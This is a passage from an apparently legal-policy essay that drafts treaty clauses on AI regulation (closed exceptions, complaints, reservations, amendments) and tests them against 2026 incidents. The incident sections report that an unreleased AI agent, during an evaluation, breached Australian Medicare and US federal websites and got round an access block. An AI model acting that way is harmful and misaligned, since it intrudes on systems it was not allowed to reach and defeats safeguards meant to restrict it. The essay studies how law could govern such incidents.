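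The licensing duty is much more contentious, because it determines who may enter a market. Start-ups could argue that it protects OpenAI from competition. A small country with no developers would have to pay for a regulator with little to do, though it could share one with its neighbours. Licensing still intrudes deeply on economic policy, and a government that thinks light regulation is good for growth has a legitimate reason to resist it.

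In federal countries, limits on national power are a further problem. *Bond* shows how reluctant the US Supreme Court is to let a statute implementing a treaty cover ordinary criminal cases, and Congress cannot order state officials to run a federal programme. A federal regulator could still license companies that sell AI across the country, but its authority over a welfare model that a state agency built for its own use would be less secure.

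Negotiators could add that each party acts "in accordance with its constitutional processes", as the Chemical Weapons Convention and ENMOD do. This wording lets a country choose which level of government acts, but not whether to act. The federal clause in the Council of Europe's convention gives countries too much leeway by comparison.

States can take years to pass laws even when a treaty clearly requires them. In 2003, six years after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, its parties agreed that they still needed to draw up a plan of action on national implementation. An AI treaty should set a deadline for passing the required laws, perhaps two years.

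### A closed list of exceptions

Broad exceptions, like those for security, defence and research in the Council of Europe's convention, can undo all of this. A closed list would be much shorter:

> This treaty applies to all public and private activities except (a) tests on systems with no connection to outside networks, and (b) police uses that the annex lists and a court has authorised. A Party may withhold information where necessary to protect essential national security interests, but may not exempt an activity for that reason.

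Under this wording, a government could not send an autonomous drone against demonstrators unless the annex listed that use, and it could not exempt an intelligence agency's contractor. The list of police uses should be exhaustive to avoid a dispute like the one over "law enforcement" in the chemical weapons ban.

The exception for tests would have mattered in June 2026. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that its unreleased model breached the websites during an evaluation. If a treaty exempted all research on unreleased systems, the US government could argue that the treaty didn't cover any of the incident. Even the Council of Europe's narrower research exception leaves some room for that argument. An exception limited to sealed tests would rule it out, because the agent was on the open internet.

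Military powers would oppose this list, with some justification. Nobody can foresee every legitimate use of AI in defence, and a government won't let its most sensitive work be governed by a list it can't change without other governments' consent. Miotti's draft, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, covers "civilian or military development", but no government has adopted it. If negotiators had to give way, they could exempt only military operations during an armed conflict. That would bring in more states while still covering domestic surveillance and peacetime policing, the areas where a government is most likely to use AI on its own population.

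### Complaints, courts and reservations

A duty toward people at home is hard to enforce if only an injured state may complain. The treaty should open complaints to everyone who has joined:

> Each Party owes its duties under this treaty to all other Parties. Any Party may complain of any alleged breach, whether or not it or its nationals have suffered harm, and may refer the complaint to the International Court of Justice. Each Party shall let persons harmed by a violation claim compensation from the developer in that Party's courts.

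Under this wording, Australia could bring a case against the United States even if a dosing system killed only Americans, as The Gambia did against Myanmar over the Rohingya. "Any alleged breach" comes from the European Convention on Human Rights, and it avoids the argument over "parties to the dispute" that Judge Xue raised about the Genocide Convention. The last sentence of the wording would help the injured woman in Ohio. After *Medellín* she would probably still need Congress to pass a statute, but the United States would be in breach of the treaty if Congress did not.

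Unfriendly governments could use this clause to harass each other, as India feared in 1948. A greater difficulty is that the United States and China both avoid the Court's jurisdiction, so making it compulsory would probably keep them out of the treaty. A treaty without them would not cover most of the leading developers.

The best compromise is to keep the statement that duties are owed to all parties, move the Court into an optional protocol, and require every party to answer written questions. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a government ten days to answer a request for clarification, and MIRI proposes five for AI. A government that left its own citizens unprotected would then at least have to explain why to the other parties.

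The treaty also needs a rule on opting out:

> No Party may make a reservation to these articles. They bind a Party in full unless it has made a declaration that this treaty expressly allows.

If a treaty does not mention reservations, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows them unless they are incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose, and states often disagree about which reservations are incompatible. The United States could then accept clause B "except for systems used wholly within the United States", which would restore the narrow reading. Article 34 of the Council of Europe's convention permits only the federal reservation (Council of Europe, 2024). But that convention relies on each party to declare how it will deal with companies, and most signatories have not done so. Under the rule above, a government that declares nothing instead owes the full duty.

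Some legislatures will object to a ban on reservations, particularly the US Senate, which often attaches conditions to its consent. The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that states would join anyway. It permits no reservations to its articles, yet it has 193 parties, including the United States, China and Russia. The Senate still attached 28 conditions to its consent, without calling them reservations. However, poison gas was a much less profitable industry than AI, so states may be less willing to accept such a ban in an AI treaty. The ban also would not stop the Senate from declaring the treaty non-self-executing.

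### Repairs after signature

Governments that have already signed a treaty with the original clauses have several ways to improve it.

The easiest option is an interpretive declaration, in which one state announces how it understands the text. Norway could declare that it reads "persons" in clause B to include Norwegians. That would be good evidence against Norway in a later dispute, but it would not bind anyone else. A declaration can also make matters worse. If the United States declared that "persons" meant people abroad, other parties could treat the declaration as a reservation, because under the Vienna Convention a statement's effect, not its title, determines whether it is one.

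States can also agree on understandings when they finish the text, as ENMOD's negotiators did. The legal weight of such understandings is uncertain, and UNODA describes ENMOD's both as an integral part of the convention and as part of the negotiating record. AI negotiators could avoid that doubt if every signatory adopted the understanding and stated that it forms part of the treaty's context under Article 31. They should do this before the first ratifications, because each legislature will want to know what it is approving.

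Once the treaty is in force, the parties can meet and agree on what it means. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention did this in 1996, when they confirmed that it bans the use of biological weapons. An agreement that "persons" includes a party's own nationals would carry great weight if every party supported it. A majority vote would carry less weight against the states that voted against it, as the dispute over the 2021 decision on aerosolised drugs shows. Governments are also wary of giving a meeting this role. Portfolio suggests that some hesitate to ratify the Council of Europe's convention partly because its Conference of the Parties would interpret the text and gradually build common expectations.

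This method works better for deciding whom the treaty protects than for deciding what a state must do about companies. "Persons" can easily have the wider meaning. But a decision that "protect" means "license developers, inspect them and report every three days" would add duties that no legislature had approved, and a court might refuse to accept it as interpretation.

New duties need an amendment or a protocol, and amendments are slow. Under Article 28 of the Council of Europe's convention, an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so each new member makes the text harder to change. MIRI's draft treaty would also require unanimity, but an amendment recommended by the treaty's council would pass unless a party rejected it within 90 days. MIRI's drafters note that states have never amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty, and have negotiated separate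 space treaties instead.

A protocol binds only the states that join it, so a reluctant government cannot block the others. The preamble to the Council of Europe's convention mentions "further instruments" on specific issues. Norway and the EU could use a protocol to promise each other that they would license advanced models, including models that only their own residents use. Americans would gain nothing from it unless the United States joined. Still, a protocol is probably the most realistic way to add duties on developers, while a unanimous decision by the parties is the best way to settle the meaning of "persons".

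### The 2026 incidents under both versions

Suppose again that the United States and Australia had joined the treaty before June 2026, and that OpenAI's agents count as dangerous systems listed in the annex.

| Incident | Original clause A | Original clause B | Rewritten clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, Australia | No American breach, because a private company ran the agent | Uncertain, because the agent harmed no identified person | Probable American breach, and Australia can complain |
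| US federal websites | No breach, for the same reason | Uncertain, and foreign governments would struggle to complain | The same probable breach, and any party can complain |

Under the rewritten treaty, Australia could point out that the United States had not required a licence to run an unreleased model on the open internet without the usual safeguards. That breach would have existed before the agent reached Australia, so Australia would not have to prove that the United States could have stopped this particular agent. The details of the incident would matter more to whether the regulator, if there had been one, had been diligent. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal refused the agent access to certain information and that the agent got round the block. A test before internal use should look for that kind of behaviour.

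The reporting rule would have made the clearest practical difference. OpenAI's report would have been due by 15 August at the latest, almost four weeks before the company emailed Australia. OpenAI sent that email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where Australian staff first noticed it almost 36 hours later. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office took nine days to hear of the intrusion. The rewritten clause doesn't specify who must receive the report. It should require the developer to tell its own regulator, and the regulator to tell its foreign counterpart at once.

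The American incidents would lead to the same finding about licences, although the agents apparently took nothing secret. It is less certain that the reporting duty would apply, because OpenAI could reasonably deny that reposting public information was a "serious incident". But the Los Angeles Times reports that the company was concerned enough about the incidents to warn the agencies. If the treaty's definition covered them, Australia could ask the United States why it had no rule requiring that warning, even though no Australian had lost anything.

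Both incidents also show a weakness in the new clause B, which still protects only "persons". The rewritten clause A covers the incidents because its object is the dangerous system, but a lawyer relying on clause B alone would have difficulty arguing that it covers them. Negotiators could fix this by adding "and public services" after "all persons".
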